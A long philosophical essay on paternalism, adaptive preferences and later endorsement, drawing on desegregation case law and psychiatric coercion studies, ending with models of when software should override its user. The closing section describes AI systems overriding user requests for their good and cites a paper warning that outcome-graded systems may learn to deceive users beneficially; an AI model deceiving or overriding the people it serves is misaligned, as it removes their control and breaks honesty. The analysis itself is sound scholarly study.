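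Later experience also suggests that voluntary methods had limits. Education Week (1984) quoted Eugene Royster, lead author on two 1979 studies of magnet schools, which use special programmes to attract pupils of different races. He thought voluntary techniques could bring some improvement but would not desegregate schools significantly without "some type of mandatory backup system". The Justice Department still maintained that voluntary methods could work. If Royster was right, a milder remedy may need the threat of a harsher one to work, so testing it alone would make it look less promising than it is.

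### The school board's duty

The ruling in *Green* rests on the board's constitutional duty to dismantle the two school systems that Virginia had created by law, so it does not depend on any of these explanations. The U.S. Supreme Court objected that the plan shifted this duty onto children and their parents. Similarly, a company that has poisoned a river must clean it up even if the villagers have come to prefer bottled water, whether or not that preference is autonomous.

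The remedy compelled people partly for the good of others. It also bound white families, whose refusal to attend Watkins helped keep the system segregated for everyone else. A law that stops some people from perpetuating a wrong against others is consistent with Mill's principle, whatever effect it has on their characters.

In *Choice in the Transition* (1986), the American legal scholar Paul Gewirtz brings the ruling closer to Sunstein's argument. He treats limits on choice as part of correcting a past wrong. Segregation may still shape people's choices after it ends, so a court that has to undo its effects cannot take those choices at face value. The limits last only for a transition period, after which free choice can return.

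This requires less evidence than Sunstein's first condition. A court needs proof that the state segregated its schools, which in New Kent was a matter of public record, and good reason to think that segregation still affects what families choose. It does not need certainty about what any particular parent would otherwise have wanted. But if families still choose separate schools ten years later, the court has to decide whether segregation is still distorting their choices or they simply prefer those schools, because a court that always assumes distortion will never end the transition.

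*Bazemore v. Friday*, a 1986 Supreme Court ruling, suggests that adaptation was not the legal basis of *Green*. The case concerned youth and homemaking clubs in North Carolina that had once been segregated by policy. Anyone could now join any club, but many still had members of only one race. The Court found this acceptable and distinguished *Green* because children have to go to school, while joining a club is voluntary. If the worry in *Green* had been that segregation distorts people's wishes, it should have applied equally to the clubs.

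*Green* therefore supports Sunstein's claim that opening an option may not be enough. It gives much weaker support to compelling people for their own good, because the board's duty would have justified the remedy even if nobody's preferences in the county had been distorted.

### How quickly the preference has to change

Sunstein's third condition is that the preference can change quickly. A simple model shows why speed matters. Suppose compulsion lasts *T* years. A person resents it for the first *t* years, at a cost of *k* a year, and then comes to value what it provides, gaining *b* a year. Compulsion leaves this person better off only if

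*b*(*T* − *t*) > *kt*, or equivalently *t* < *bT*/(*b* + *k*).

If a year of resentment is as bad as a year of appreciation is good, the preference has to change before half the remaining school years have passed for the policy to do more good than harm. A child with twelve years of school left would have to change their mind within six years, and a sixteen-year-old with two years left would have to do so within one. If resentment is three times as bad, those limits fall to three years and six months. The same policy could be good for the youngest pupils and bad for the oldest, which an official who counts only the eventual benefits will miss.

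In the model, people gain nothing until their preference changes. That is roughly true of taking part in running a firm, if the point is to live a fuller life by doing so. It is less true of schools, where a child moved from an overcrowded class to a smaller one may learn more from the first week, even while hating it. How quickly the preference changes matters most when the good that compulsion is meant to provide depends on the person wanting it.

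Slow change causes other problems. People who object to a rule for long enough find ways around it, for instance by moving to a private school, and the state then has to enforce the rule more strictly or accept that it binds only those who can't afford to leave. Slow change is also hard to tell from no change. Five years into a policy that needs twenty to work, an official who is wrong about people's preferences will see much the same resentment as one who is right. If change is expected to be quick, officials can see that a policy has failed soon enough to stop it.

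In New Kent, the grade plan immediately changed where pupils went to school, but that does not show how fast attitudes changed. Graduates' later accounts of their desegregated schools are better evidence.

### How courts compare remedies

Sunstein's second condition resembles tests that courts already use, such as the least restrictive alternative in American mental health law. A leading case is *Lake v. Cameron* (1966). Police in Washington, DC, found Catherine Lake wandering when she was about sixty. She was confused and sometimes unable to look after herself, but she was no danger to others. A court committed her to a large psychiatric hospital, and she asked to be released.

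On appeal, Judge David Bazelon held that the state should not restrict people for their own protection more than that protection requires. Before confining Lake, the lower court had to consider alternatives, such as an identity card, a home health aide or a place in a nursing home. The government had to help find them, since a confused woman in a hospital could hardly do so herself. The lower court found no suitable alternative, so Lake stayed in the hospital.

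Lake's case shows that "unworkable" is ambiguous. A home health aide might have kept her safe if anyone had been willing to pay for one. If officials may call a remedy unworkable because they chose not to fund it, they can meet the condition simply by withholding money, but a rule that never let them consider cost could allow a single patient to claim an unlimited share of the budget. A sensible rule would require them to spend at least as much on the milder remedy as they are about to spend on compulsion.

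Courts in Germany, Canada and elsewhere use a broader test of proportionality. A measure that restricts a right must have a legitimate aim and be capable of advancing it. It must also be necessary, meaning no milder measure would advance the aim equally well. Finally, its benefits must justify the burden it imposes.

In 2011, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied this test to a man in a secure psychiatric hospital who objected to antipsychotic drugs. It held that the state may treat such a patient by force only if his illness prevents him from understanding that he needs treatment or from acting on that understanding. Staff must first seriously try to win his agreement, taking as much time as needed and putting no improper pressure on him. Less intrusive treatment must have no prospect of success, and the expected benefit of forced treatment must clearly outweigh the burden. The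 court struck down the state law on forced treatment because it did not meet these standards.

A measure can pass the necessity part of the proportionality test and still fail the final part. Suppose a ban would prevent 100 injuries, while a warning would prevent 80 with a tenth of the burden. The ban passes the necessity test because the warning is less effective, but it fails the final test if preventing another 20 injuries is not worth ten times the burden. England's Mental Capacity Act has a requirement similar to the necessity test. People who act for someone without capacity must consider whether a less restrictive course would achieve the purpose "as effectively", and a course that is only 80 percent as effective would not.

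Sunstein's stricter condition would rule out the ban, because the warning works. The ruling in *Green* would also fail it, or come close to failing it, because the choice plan moved 115 pupils and a better default might have moved more. The justices only had to find that other available methods were likely to work sooner and more fully, not that choice could never work.

### Nudges and whose ends they serve

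Sunstein's later work gives milder remedies a more prominent role. In *The Storrs Lectures*, Sunstein (2013) drew on his three years as head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations. His "first (and only) law" of regulation informed by behavioural research is that the best response to people's errors is usually a nudge, such as a disclosure, warning or default rule. People differ and governments make mistakes, so measures that someone with unusual needs can ignore are usually best.

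In one of Sunstein's examples, car buyers pass over fuel-efficient models that would save them money. The US Environmental Protection Agency suggested several possible reasons, including that buyers lack information and that even informed buyers give too little weight to savings that are years away. A fuel-economy label addresses the first problem but may do little about the second. When a label isn't enough, Sunstein allows for stronger measures, including mandates, if their benefits justify their costs.

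This is in one way more permissive than his 1986 position, because a mandate judged by its costs and benefits can be justified even when a nudge works fairly well. But the two works address different problems, since the car buyer already wants to save money, while the employees do not yet want a vote.

That difference is also central to one of the main criticisms of nudging. Defenders of nudges say they help people do better by their own standards. The economist Robert Sugden, in *Do People Really Want to Be Nudged Towards Healthy Lifestyles?* (2017), doubts that people generally have consistent preferences hidden beneath their errors. If they don't, the planner has to decide what they "really" want, as a cafeteria manager does by hiding the cake from people who like cake but also want to be thin.

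Registering employees to vote by default is even more open to this objection. Its defenders can't say that it serves an end employees already have, so it either gives them a new one or relies on their not bothering to opt out. It is still much milder than compulsion because they can opt out, but its purpose may be just as controversial.

Sunstein replies that some arrangement of choices is inevitable. This is a good reply in the case of New Kent, where the board had to put pupils who made no choice somewhere, and keeping them in a segregated school was no more neutral than sending them to the nearest one. But it does not show which default is best. Officials can also sometimes avoid a default by requiring people to choose, as the New Kent plan did for first and eighth graders, although an employee who has never thought about the matter may then answer more or less at random.

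Another economist, Edward Glaeser, argues in *Paternalism and Psychology* (2006) that gentle methods can be harder to control than open ones. Voters can see a tax and look up its rate, but a government's efforts to change how people feel about a product are harder to monitor. This is a reason to judge remedies by how visible they are as well as by how much choice they leave. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly uses research on human error to argue that if people often fail to get what they want, coercion is sometimes the better way to help them. Her argument is strongest where nearly everyone shares the goal, so it does little to justify forcing votes on people who have never wanted them.

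### What counts as failure

Before turning to compulsion, officials have to decide whether the milder remedy failed. The simplest measure is whether people changed their behaviour, but it counts everyone who considers an option and rejects it as a failure of the policy. If the aim was to give people a real alternative to choose from, the policy also succeeds when someone understands that alternative and turns it down.

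Some Black pupils did oppose reassignment. In a case soon after *Bowman*, the same federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, heard from pupils who supported freedom of choice because they wanted to remain in the familiar surroundings of all-Black schools. Segregation may have shaped that wish, but the pupils may also have valued their teachers and friends, or expected to be unwelcome elsewhere. The same child could have had all of these reasons, and we cannot tell them apart by counting transfers.

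An official can do better by asking people why they refused. Suppose a firm offers its 100 employees a vote and only 20 use it. Of the other 80, 15 never heard about the offer, 20 are afraid of their manager, 25 went to a few meetings and found them a waste of time, and 20 knew about the offer and felt safe but never took an interest. The firm has not yet properly offered the vote to the first two groups, because the 15 need information and the 20 who are afraid need protection. The 25 who tried the meetings know what they are refusing. Only the 20 who never took an interest fit Sunstein's explanation of why opening an option can fail, and some of them probably have other priorities.

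Even for those 20, the firm could stop short of full compulsion by requiring everyone to attend two meetings during working hours and then letting them opt out for good. This is still temporary compulsion, but it gives them the experience they lack and leaves them the final decision. It makes sense only if two meetings are enough to change someone's mind, so it depends on Sunstein's third condition as well as his second.

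The firm should decide beforehand what it will do if most employees opt out. If it would respond by requiring four meetings, and then eight, it is treating agreement as the only acceptable answer, and the employees might as well have no choice.

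## Whether later endorsement justifies compulsion

Suppose the firm makes its indifferent employees attend the two meetings, and most of them say afterwards that they are glad they went. Sunstein's fourth condition requires this kind of gladness. It is not obvious how later gladness can justify the compulsion, since the firm had to act before anyone was glad. But it does seem to answer the usual complaint against paternalism, because the people with the best reason to object have stopped objecting.

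Defenders of paternalism appeal to four kinds of approval, which are easy to confuse:

| Kind of approval | What it means | How it might apply to an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The person agrees before the intervention | She asks a colleague in January to drag her to the March meeting, whatever she says on the day |
| Hypothetical approval | The person does not agree, but would under certain conditions | He would agree to go if he knew what the meeting was about |
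| Predicted approval | The person has not agreed, but probably will | Most people like him have come to value the meetings |
| Later endorsement | The person approves after the intervention | He says in June that he is glad he went |

Sunstein's condition describes later endorsement, but an official who has to decide now can rely only on a prediction of it.

### Ulysses at the mast

Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He orders his crew to plug their ears, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. When he does beg, they tie him tighter. Gerald Dworkin uses this story in his older article on paternalism. Few people would say that the crew wrong Ulysses, since they override what he wants at that moment on his own earlier instructions. People who set limits on their future social media use bind themselves in a similar way, as do psychiatric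 patients who instruct doctors to treat them in a later crisis even if they refuse at the time.

Self-binding works only if the earlier instruction has more authority than the later refusal, and it doesn't gain that authority just by coming first. Davies (2017), in *Paternalism and Evaluative Shift*, considers someone who once wanted an intervention to happen at a later time but opposes it when that time comes. He agrees that the earlier wish gives nobody a reason to intervene unless something, such as a lack of autonomy, discredits the present one. The Sirens' song discredits Ulysses's later wish to be untied.

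This kind of approval does little to help with adaptive preferences. Employees who never thought of running their firm have no reason to bind themselves to run it, and the woman who goes hungry for her family might well bind herself to keep going hungry. As a young bride, she could ask her sisters to hold her to her duties if she ever started taking a full share of the food. If she later wanted a full share, her sisters would be following her instructions when they took away her plate.

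### What a person would have agreed to

Dworkin thinks rational people would accept some limited restrictions as insurance against their own foreseeable lapses. Donald VanDeVeer, in *Paternalistic Intervention* (1986), instead asks what the person being restricted would agree to if they knew the relevant facts and their normal capacities were intact. His test makes more allowance for unusual people, whose values may differ from those of an imaginary rational person.

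Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, explains why approval that nobody has given is puzzling. A patient arrives at a hospital unconscious, and doctors give her a blood transfusion because she would have agreed to it. But she didn't agree, and it is no comfort to a thirsty person that there would have been water in other circumstances. Her hypothetical agreement also looks redundant:

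1. The transfusion is permissible because she would agree to it.
2. She would agree because of certain reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of her reasons, and her hypothetical agreement does no work.

Enoch accepts that the patient's agreement depends on further reasons but denies that this makes the agreement irrelevant. She might agree because she fears death, because she always obeys doctors, or because she has a philosophy paper to finish, and the doctors don't need to know which. He compares this to solubility. Materials with different physical structures can all dissolve in water, and their solubility may explain some biological fact better than any one of those structures does.

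Enoch also imagines a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist who would refuse the transfusion on religious grounds. Neither patient has said anything, and survival may be equally good for both. He is not certain that treating the second would be wrong, but he is sure the cases differ morally, and the natural way to describe the difference is that only the first patient would agree to the transfusion.

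The force of hypothetical consent depends largely on the conditions under which the person would agree. The condition "if she were conscious" changes little about her, but "if she were rational" is more suspect because it may already include the reasons her agreement was meant to supplement. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation, by fitting the treatment to the patient's own deep commitments, but not sovereignty, because she has not made the final decision.

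To claim that the woman who goes hungry would consent to being fed, a paternalist has to imagine a much bigger change in her conditions. Perhaps she would agree if she had grown up where wives ate as much as their husbands. But a woman with that upbringing would have different commitments, and the actual woman's commitments are a reason against feeding her, much as the Christian Scientist's are a reason against the transfusion. An official who relies on what she would have wanted after a different childhood is relying on a judgement about her childhood, and her hypothetical consent adds no further justification.

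### When a person's values will change anyway

Parents often overrule children, believing that the children will thank them one day. Dworkin describes this as a wager on what the child will come to welcome. Davies makes a related argument about competent adults, using the example of a woman who cares far more about being young than about being old. She saves nothing and neglects any health problem that won't trouble her until later. She knows the consequences and thinks they are worth accepting. When she is old and badly off, she thinks her younger self had the wrong values.

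Davies calls this an evaluative shift and distinguishes it from ordinary regret. Someone who loses a sensible bet may regret losing and still think the bet was right, whereas the old woman rejects the values she acted on. She may even have foreseen this when she was young and counted her future regret as one more disadvantage of her choice.

Davies argues that when such a shift is coming, three familiar objections to paternalism lose their force and may even support it. The first is that it is arrogant to claim to know people's values better than they do. Davies replies that people are experts only on their present values. They have to predict what they will care about in forty years, and someone who has watched others grow old may predict it better. The second objection is that people should be the authors of their own lives. But if nobody stops the young woman, she will shape her life only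 while she is young and will lack the means to live as she sees fit in old age. The third is that paternalism is disrespectful. Davies answers that a state can make her save without thinking her foolish, because it is giving weight to two conflicting judgements from the same person.

Davies claims only that a person's later judgement should not automatically lose to her earlier one, not that it should always win. He says we should ask at which stage of her life she would suffer the greater loss. The state could instead let her spend freely and rescue her in old age, which would not be paternalistic. Davies replies that if rescue would cost other people far more, they may choose compulsion as the cheaper course. That seems reasonable, though it means part of the case for compulsion is no longer about her own good.

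Nobody can be certain that a particular young person will change in this way, so Davies extends the argument to cases of risk. He thinks the case for intervening is strongest when there is a considerable risk both that the person will fall below some decent minimum and that by then they will see their earlier choice very differently. He would not stop someone from getting a tattoo that she may one day find crass. She could still live by her new values with the tattoo, and many people go on liking theirs. A compulsory pension is safer if the expected change never comes, because an old woman who never changed her mind still gets the money.

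This is a good argument for pensions, but it does not apply to most adaptive preferences. The young woman will grow old whether or not anyone interferes, and she may later have a complaint if the state does nothing. The woman who goes hungry may stay content for life if everyone leaves her alone. If her values would change only because the state made her eat, no later self would have a complaint if the state did nothing. Davies himself says that we have no reason to respect values that nobody holds or ever will hold. His argument would apply to her if her community were already changing and most women of her age were likely to reject the custom within ten years.

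### How an intervention can manufacture its own approval

When an intervention changes the person who will judge it, their approval may be merely one of its effects. John Rawls had this danger in mind in the passage that Fernández Núñez quotes. Rawls allows paternalism only where reason and will have evidently failed, and he wants it to follow the person's more permanent aims or, where those are unknown, to provide goods that people need whatever their aims. He calls paternalistic principles "a protection against our own irrationality", and he denies that they permit attacks on someone's convictions and character by whatever means will win that person's approval afterwards.

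A hypothetical case shows how badly later endorsement can fail as a test of whether compulsion was justified. A man likes living alone. He grew up on a remote farm with no other children nearby, and investigators establish beyond doubt that he prefers solitude only because company was never available. The government sends him invitations, and when he ignores them, it takes him to a residential institute. Staff there keep him short of sleep, remove his books and praise him whenever he speaks warmly of the group. Within six months he loves communal life, and he stays grateful until he dies.

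The case meets all four of Sunstein's conditions: the distortion is certain, milder measures failed, the preference changed quickly, and the man is glad in the end. The institute could also work in reverse, on a woman who grew up in a crowded flat and never had the chance to be alone. She would leave as a contented recluse, just as grateful as the man. If both changes pass the test, it gives no guidance about which to make. It also favours whichever government has the most effective methods of changing preferences.

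Sunstein surely never meant to allow such methods, but the conditions do not exclude them, and less extreme cases raise the same difficulty. In *Changing People's Preferences by the State and the Law*, Porat argues that governments should sometimes try to change what people want as well as satisfy it. If people lost their taste for sweet food, for example, they might be healthier and just as satisfied with what they ate. Porat adds that laws shape preferences anyway, and suggests that it would be better to do this openly than by accident. The example is persuasive because people can recognise health as a benefit both before and after their tastes change. Their satisfaction with the new diet is weaker evidence, since a campaign that gave them a taste for some other food would leave them satisfied with that too.

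### Three ways to repair the test

One repair is to count approval only if it came from a process that the person could accept. This seems to rule out the institute, but the result depends on when we ask him. He may approve of even the sleepless nights afterwards, but he will reject the whole scheme if asked beforehand, as will nearly everyone whom a government has to compel. It makes more sense to look at which ways of changing his mind he already accepts. He probably accepts that trying something or hearing an argument can properly change his views, and that exhaustion cannot. Requiring employees to sit through two ordinary meetings would pass this version of the test.

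A second repair is to require that the person still approve after learning how the approval arose. We could show the man the institute's training manual and see whether he is still grateful. This resembles Colburn's test for hidden influences and has the same weakness, because a man who has been conditioned thoroughly enough will still be grateful after reading the manual. The requirement would still exclude some methods. Porat notes that softer attempts to change preferences may work only if they remain somewhat obscure, and a government could not rely on such attempts if it had to explain them to the people it used them on.

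The third repair is to require that people be able to refuse. Approval is weak evidence if withholding it would have brought more meetings or a longer stay. If employees can leave for good after two meetings without penalty, their staying is better evidence. But being allowed to leave isn't enough, since the man could walk out of the institute after six months and would not want to. We also need some reason to think he could have disliked it. One sign would be that a fair number of people who go through the same process dislike it and say so.

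Suppose an official thinks an intervention is equally likely to have helped or harmed someone. If 80 percent of people helped by such interventions approve of them, but only 20 percent of people harmed do, then the person's approval raises the chance that the intervention helped from 50 to 80 percent. If the intervention makes 95 percent of people approve whether it helped or harmed them, the chance stays at 50 percent. The official therefore needs to know how often people approve of interventions that didn't help them. Surveys of the people compelled can't show this by themselves.

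The three repairs exclude crude indoctrination and make approval more informative, but not conclusive. Someone may come to approve through experience, with full knowledge and freedom to object, and still be making the best of what happened. The repairs also work only after the person has been through the intervention, so an official deciding whether to compel someone has to rely on what people who went through it earlier have said.

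### What psychiatric patients say afterwards

The best evidence of this kind comes from psychiatry, where doctors often treat people against their will and researchers can ask them about it later. *Coercion in psychiatric care*, a review, describes the belief that patients will eventually be grateful as the "thank you" test. It cites earlier research in which 33 to 81 percent of involuntary patients came to see their admission as justified or their treatment as beneficial.

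The results depend heavily on whom researchers ask and when. At the Maudsley Hospital in London, researchers followed patients who, on arrival, had lacked the capacity to make the main decision about their treatment, and asked them within about a month whether the right decisions had been made for them. Another team asked involuntary patients in eleven European countries whether their admission had been right. *Patients' views and readmissions 1 year after involuntary hospitalisation* (Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, 2009) followed involuntary patients from 22 English hospitals for a year. *Perceived Coercion and Change in Perceived Need for Admission* (Guarda and colleagues, 2007) examined whether patients with eating disorders who denied on admission that they needed to be in hospital later changed their minds.

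| Patients | When asked | Number who answered | Share who approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| London patients who had regained capacity | Within about a month | 35, from 115 who had lacked it | 83 percent |
| Involuntary patients in eleven European countries | After three months | 1,497 of 4,651 eligible | 63 percent |
| Involuntary patients in England (Priebe and colleagues) | After a year | 396 of 1,570 eligible | 40 percent |
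| Eating disorder patients who had denied needing hospital (Guarda and colleagues) | After two weeks | 46, from 139 with complete answers | 43 percent |

The London figure is the most relevant to the fourth condition because it reports the views of people who had regained the capacity to decide for themselves. But it covers only 35 people, of whom 29, or 83 percent, approved. Another 59 patients had not regained capacity at follow-up, and 20 of the 49 who could answer the question approved. The approval rate among everyone who answered was therefore 58 percent, and the known approvals came to 43 percent of the original 115 patients.

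The people who recovered quickly may also have been the ones whom treatment helped most, so their approval is unsurprising. The test of capacity may also favour approval slightly. It covers whether patients appreciate their situation, which roughly means accepting that what doctors say about their illness applies to them. A patient who still insists that nothing was ever wrong is less likely both to pass and to approve of the admission. However, the researchers assessed capacity before asking for patients' views, so the answers could not influence the assessment.

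Dropout matters even more in the English study. After a year, about 158 of the 1,570 people whom the researchers hoped to study said that their admission had been justified. The true figure could be anywhere from 10 percent, if none of the missing patients would have agreed, to 85 percent, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely. Some patients had moved away, some were too ill, seven had died between the first and last interviews, and 81 refused the last one. People who resent being in hospital are probably less willing to talk to researchers about it, and Priebe and colleagues thought that a complete sample might have given a figure below 40 percent. But some people who were doing well may also have been unwilling to talk because they wanted to forget the episode.

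Approval may not last, either. At 20 hospitals in the same English research, 45 percent of patients approved after one month and 50 percent after three, compared with 40 percent in the full study after a year. Different numbers of patients answered each time, so it is unclear whether people changed their minds. In the European study, approval after three months ranged from 46 percent at the Swedish site to 86 percent at the Italian one, and differences in diagnosis and symptoms did not explain the gap. Hospitals in some places may treat patients better, or patients there may be less willing to criticise doctors.

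These figures do not all concern paternalism. Staff had recorded a risk to other people as a reason for admitting 40 percent of the English patients who gave a first interview. If a hospital detains someone to protect other people, the justification doesn't depend on whether that person later endorses the detention.

### Gratitude and the wish not to have suffered for nothing

Guarda and colleagues studied patients with anorexia and bulimia in a specialist programme at Johns Hopkins in the United States. Of the 139 who completed questionnaires on arrival and two weeks later, 46 did not at first agree that they needed to be there, and 20 of those 46 had changed their minds by the second questionnaire. Adults changed their minds more often (17 of 30) than patients under 18 (3 of 16).

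*Eating Disorders and Coercion*, an editorial published alongside the study, took this as support for pressing severely ill patients into treatment and as a sign that it quickly restores their autonomy. That reads too much into the result. All the adults had formally admitted themselves, though often under pressure from others, so the study did not test legal compulsion. The patients were also still in hospital and, as Guarda and colleagues acknowledge, may have wanted to please the staff or go home sooner. *Perspectives on Involuntary Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, a later review, suggests that such changes might reflect better decision-making or might mean that patients have given up resisting.

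If researchers re-interview only the people who were most opposed, they can also overestimate how much views change, because some will give milder answers by chance. Across all 139 patients, average agreement that they needed to be in hospital rose only from 3.9 to 4.1 on a five-point scale.

An earlier American study avoids one of these difficulties because it questioned general psychiatric patients four to eight weeks after they had left hospital. Of those who had denied needing admission, 52 percent later thought they had needed it. Staff could no longer keep them in hospital, so their answers are better evidence of a real change of mind, though nearly half still did not think they had needed admission.

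Patients can also decide that they needed hospital and still feel that they were coerced. In both American studies, patients' sense of coercion stayed about the same even when their view of the need for admission changed. A patient might think that doctors were right to admit her but wrong to have four people hold her down. *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a study in which 51 percent of committed patients said they had been violated as a person during their care. Guarda and colleagues note that most involuntary patients express no gratitude for being admitted, even though they may later consider it justified. If Sunstein's condition requires people to be glad, many of those in the table may not meet it.

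Patients who are later grateful may be grateful for something other than the compulsion. In the English study, patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to say a year later that their admission was justified. Good care may have made the admission worthwhile, but a patient may also be thankful for a kind nurse and let that influence her answer about the detention. The nurse might have helped her just as much if she had been treated as an outpatient.

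People also dislike thinking that they suffered for nothing. Psychologists attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. In a 1959 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, students who went through an embarrassing initiation to join a discussion group that turned out to be dull rated it more highly than students who had joined with little or no embarrassment. A patient who has lost a month in hospital has a similar motive to conclude that she needed to be there.

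Dissonance theory predicts a weaker effect when a person was plainly forced into the hardship, because the force already explains why they went through with it. Dissonance may therefore inflate approval more among patients who signed themselves in under pressure, like the adults in Guarda's study, than among patients whom the law detained. It can also lower approval, because someone who has spent weeks telling doctors they are wrong may find it hard to admit that the doctors were right.

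The best way to separate these effects from sound judgement would be to question similar people who were not compelled. If 60 percent of detained patients were glad they had been detained, and 60 percent of equally ill people whom doctors had left alone were glad they hadn't been, both groups might just be coming to terms with what had happened to them.

### Graduates of desegregated schools

Sunstein's main example raises the same difficulty over a longer period. For *How Desegregation Changed Us*, Wells, Holme and colleagues interviewed 242 people who graduated in 1980 from six racially mixed high schools across the United States. They report that the vast majority, of every race, greatly valued daily contact with people of other backgrounds. One white graduate from Austin called the experience "invaluable" and said it had taught him to relate to almost anyone.

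Many graduates remembered unfair treatment because of their race, and many described a kind of segregation within the schools, with unequal access to the most demanding courses. Their approval of mixing is more credible because they were willing to criticise how the schools had gone about it.

The researchers chose schools and graduates for variety, so the results don't give a national percentage. The researchers attended 20-year reunions at five of the six schools, and although they also tracked down graduates who had stayed away, people who were miserable at school tend to avoid reunions. Few of the graduates could compare the mixed school with the one they would otherwise have attended, and some pupils at all-Black schools were attached enough to theirs to ask the Fourth Circuit to let them stay.

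It is also unclear whose preferences the policy overrode. The class of 1980 started kindergarten in 1967, and many of them were young children when the courts and school boards acted. Much of the resistance came from adults. People who grow up with an arrangement and later value it may not have changed their minds about it, and a graduate's approval doesn't show whether their parents ever came to approve. Approval after more than 20 years also doesn't show that anyone's preference changed quickly, as Sunstein's third condition requires.

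The graduates' later choices make their endorsement harder to interpret. According to Wells and colleagues, 75 percent of the white graduates and about 60 percent of all graduates lived in segregated neighbourhoods. Among graduates with school-age children, only about half of the white graduates sent them to racially diverse schools, compared with about two-thirds of the Black and Latino graduates. A sceptic could say that praising integration is easy and that people's choices show what they really want.

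I think this conclusion is too hasty. Many graduates said they had trouble finding diverse schools, and Education Week (2004) reported that many felt pressure to choose the schools with the highest test scores, which for white parents often meant less diverse ones. No single family could integrate a school by enrolling its children there. People can sincerely support a rule that binds everyone without acting on it alone, just as they can favour higher taxes without sending the government extra money. If that explains the graduates' choices, their approval supports desegregation as a common rule, but it is weak evidence that compulsion turned them into people who would choose it for themselves.

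### People who never approve

Even a sincere, well-informed endorsement might only be evidence that an intervention was right. The philosopher Rosemary Carter gave endorsement a larger role in *Justifying Paternalism* (1977). She argued that people can give up their right against interference by consenting to it, either beforehand or afterwards.

If later endorsement is what justifies compulsion, then whether an act was justified can depend on events that have nothing to do with it. Suppose two doctors force the same treatment on two patients with the same illness and the same prospects. Both patients recover. One thanks her doctor, but the other dies in a car crash before forming a view of the treatment. It would be strange if only the first doctor had acted rightly.

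It seems that later endorsement can waive a complaint about compulsion without justifying the compulsion. If a neighbour borrows a bicycle without asking, the owner can settle the matter by saying afterwards that she doesn't mind, but that doesn't mean the neighbour was entitled to take it. Similarly, if a doctor was right to treat a patient against her will, the reasons must have existed when the doctor acted. The patient's later thanks are a sign that those reasons were good. Enoch's defence of hypothetical consent doesn't show that later endorsement justifies compulsion, because what a patient would agree to can guide the doctor at the time, whereas her thanks come too late to do so.

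If later endorsement were necessary to justify compulsion, every patient who stayed angry would have been wronged, including one who would have died without treatment and is angry only because she hates doctors. If endorsement is only evidence that compulsion was justified, her anger doesn't settle the question, but officials still have to count it as evidence against their decision. If a hospital treats thanks as a sign of recovery and anger as a symptom, nothing a patient says can count against the hospital.

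The problem is larger when a law compels many people at once. If the European figure of 63 percent held for 1,000 people, 630 would approve and 370 would not. The 630 can waive their own complaints but not anyone else's. The state needs another justification for compelling the 370, such as the size of the danger, the lack of a workable alternative, or their inability at the time to understand what was happening to them. These reasons may justify compelling life-saving treatment, but they would hardly justify making a reluctant employee help run a firm.

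Patients may favour a similar threshold for compulsion. *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (Tan, Stewart and colleagues, 2010) reports interviews with 29 young women, aged 15 to 26, who had the illness or had recently had it. The women considered compulsory treatment appropriate when the illness threatened someone's life. Doctors can assess that danger before they act, but they can only guess whether a patient will later be grateful.

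## Mathematical models of when a machine should override its user

Software overrides a user when, for the user's own good, it does something other than what they asked. A grocery app does this if it delivers carrots instead of the crisps a customer ordered because carrots are healthier. A doctor can judge the danger to each patient individually, but software acts on rules or training, so its designers have to decide in advance what would justify an override.

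### A rule for weighing the risks

The following rule is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the user's stated preference (what they say they want) is distorted. Let *G* be the gain from an override if the distortion is real, and *L* the loss if it is not. Let *C* be the cost of compulsion itself, such as resentment and the loss of the last word, which the user bears either way. The software should override only if

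*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L* + *C*.

Suppose *G* is 10, *L* is 8 and *C* is 3. If *p* is 0.6, the expected gain is 6 and the expected losses total 6.2, so the software should do as the user asks. If *p* is 0.7, the expected gain is 7 and the expected losses total 5.4, so an override is justified, with a net gain of 1.6. The break-even point is a *p* of about 0.61.

An override that passes this test may still be worse than a milder measure. Suppose a free and harmless reminder would correct the distortion half the time. At *p* = 0.7, the reminder is worth 0.7 × 10 × 0.5 = 3.5, much more than the override. The override is better only when the software is more than about 85 percent sure of the distortion. If the reminder worked more than 70 percent of the time, the override would never be better, even if the software were certain. This comparison is looser than Sunstein's conditions, since it requires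 neither certainty nor that milder measures be unworkable.

Overriding the users who ignore the reminder can fail the break-even test even if overriding everyone before the reminder would have passed. Of 1,000 users at *p* = 0.7, 700 have a distorted preference, and 350 of them change their minds after the reminder. The other 350 ignore it, as do the 300 users whose preferences were sound. Only 54 percent of those who ignore the reminder therefore have a distorted preference, which is below the break-even point.

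The rule is only as reliable as its inputs, and *p* in particular depends heavily on how common the distortion is. The rule also favours deception. If the grocery app falsely reports that crisps are out of stock, the customer sees nothing to resent, so *C* appears to fall. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI should follow people's aspirations and not their flaws, calls this the "paternalism loophole". A system that designers grade only on outcomes "would therefore learn to deceive users for their own good", because a beneficial lie scores as well as an honest answer. The paper's remedy is to ban false assertions, whatever their benefits. That seems better than adding to *C* a fixed penalty for lying, which a large enough *G* would outweigh.

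### Learning from a user who makes mistakes

Software usually has to use its users' behavior to estimate what they really want. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot, meaning any autonomous system, that learns from a person's orders. Its example is a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident.

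In one model, a person orders an action at each step, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. Both aim to give the person what they value. Each action has features, such as the price and speed of a journey, and its value is the sum of those features, weighted by how much the person cares about each. The person knows these weights, but the robot has to infer them from the orders.

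The person sometimes orders the wrong thing, but makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The probability of ordering an action is proportional to

exp(value of the action / *β*),

where *β* measures how error-prone the person is. Near zero, they always order the best action. As *β* grows, their orders become random. With *β* = 2, the figure in the paper's simulations, someone choosing between two actions whose values differ by 2 orders the worse one about 27 percent of the time. If the values differ by 10, this happens less than 1 percent of the time.

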